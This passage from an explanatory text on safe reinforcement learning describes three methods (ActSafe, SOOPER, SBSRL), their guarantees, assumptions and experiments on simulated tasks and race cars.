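Three recent methods extend this idea to robots and other systems with continuous states and movements. In all three, the agent judges safety by the worst plausible model, or something close to it, but also has a reason to visit places it knows little about. In the grid example, such an agent would want to explore the cells above the lava because q might be 0, but it would go only as far as is safe enough under the worst plausible q.

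### ActSafe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) divides learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task and follows the safe policy from which it expects to learn the most about its environment. In the second, it maximizes reward among the policies it has found to be safe.

The designers supply at least one safe policy at the start. The set of safe policies then grows by a simple test. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

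worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where d is the limit on expected cost and D bounds how much more π could cost than π′. If a known policy has a worst-case cost of 0.05 and the limit is 0.2, the agent can add any policy that might cost up to 0.15 more. As it learns, the worst-case costs fall and more policies qualify.

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one it could have reached by such expansions. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and costs, bell-curve noise and a well-calibrated model. Finding that policy may also take a lot of data. Doubling the episode length multiplies the bound on the number of episodes by at least 64, and halving the permitted shortfall in reward multiplies it by at least four.

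### SOOPER

During ActSafe's first stage, the agent may do the task arbitrarily badly while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that avoids a separate exploration stage. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, which the designers obtain from a simulator or recorded data, and uses it as the backup. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy. If the total reaches the limit, the backup policy takes over.

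The agent practices in its learned model, where a simulated trip ends as soon as the backup policy would take over. The agent receives, as a reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the backup whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to explore.

Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. They also proved that the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average loss per episode therefore approaches zero, so the agent can't perform badly for most of its training.

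The running grid violates these assumptions because the step from floor to lava is not smooth, and SOOPER's rule would be too lenient there. The agent's cost so far is 0 until it falls in, so after 20 clean exits and with a tolerance of 0.3, the rule would allow the whole short path, just as the memoryless shield did.

In five simulated tasks, the agents started with policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER was the only one of four methods to stay within the cost limit throughout training on every task. On tasks where other methods also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tires. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

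### SBSRL

SOOPER estimates the worst case by adding a penalty for uncertainty, which can make it too cautious. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw several plausible models at random and require the policy to be safe in all of them, with a small margin. Their method, SBSRL, also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum amount of uncertainty that the agent's route must pass through to be informative. The agent maximizes reward subject to that minimum, and exploration ends when no safe policy meets it.

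The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. If each sample has a 1 percent chance of being close enough, the agent needs 299 samples for a 95 percent chance of having one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their simulations with Gaussian processes, which would give the same 95 percent only if each sample had about a 9.5 percent chance. They describe the theoretical number as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

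With enough samples, a safe initial policy and smooth dynamics, SBSRL keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. It also stops exploring after a finite number of episodes, with a policy close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. If unsafe policies separate a better policy from the initial one, the agent may never reach it.

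In simulated tasks with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within the cost limit and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit on both tasks. The main simulations drew new random errors at each step of a predicted path, which the theory doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the sampling method that the theory does cover also had no violations in five runs per task.

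Vignola and colleagues also trained a race car, using an ensemble of five neural networks in place of the Gaussian processes. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed safe in all three runs, while a version that relied on the average prediction had more serious collisions. The proofs don't apply to the neural-network version.

All three guarantees limit the expected cost of each episode. If entering lava has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.2, an agent could fall in 20 times during 100 training episodes without exceeding the limit. The methods also assume that somebody resets the agent after every episode, which is easy when a toy car hits a tire but impossible when a robot sinks into lava.
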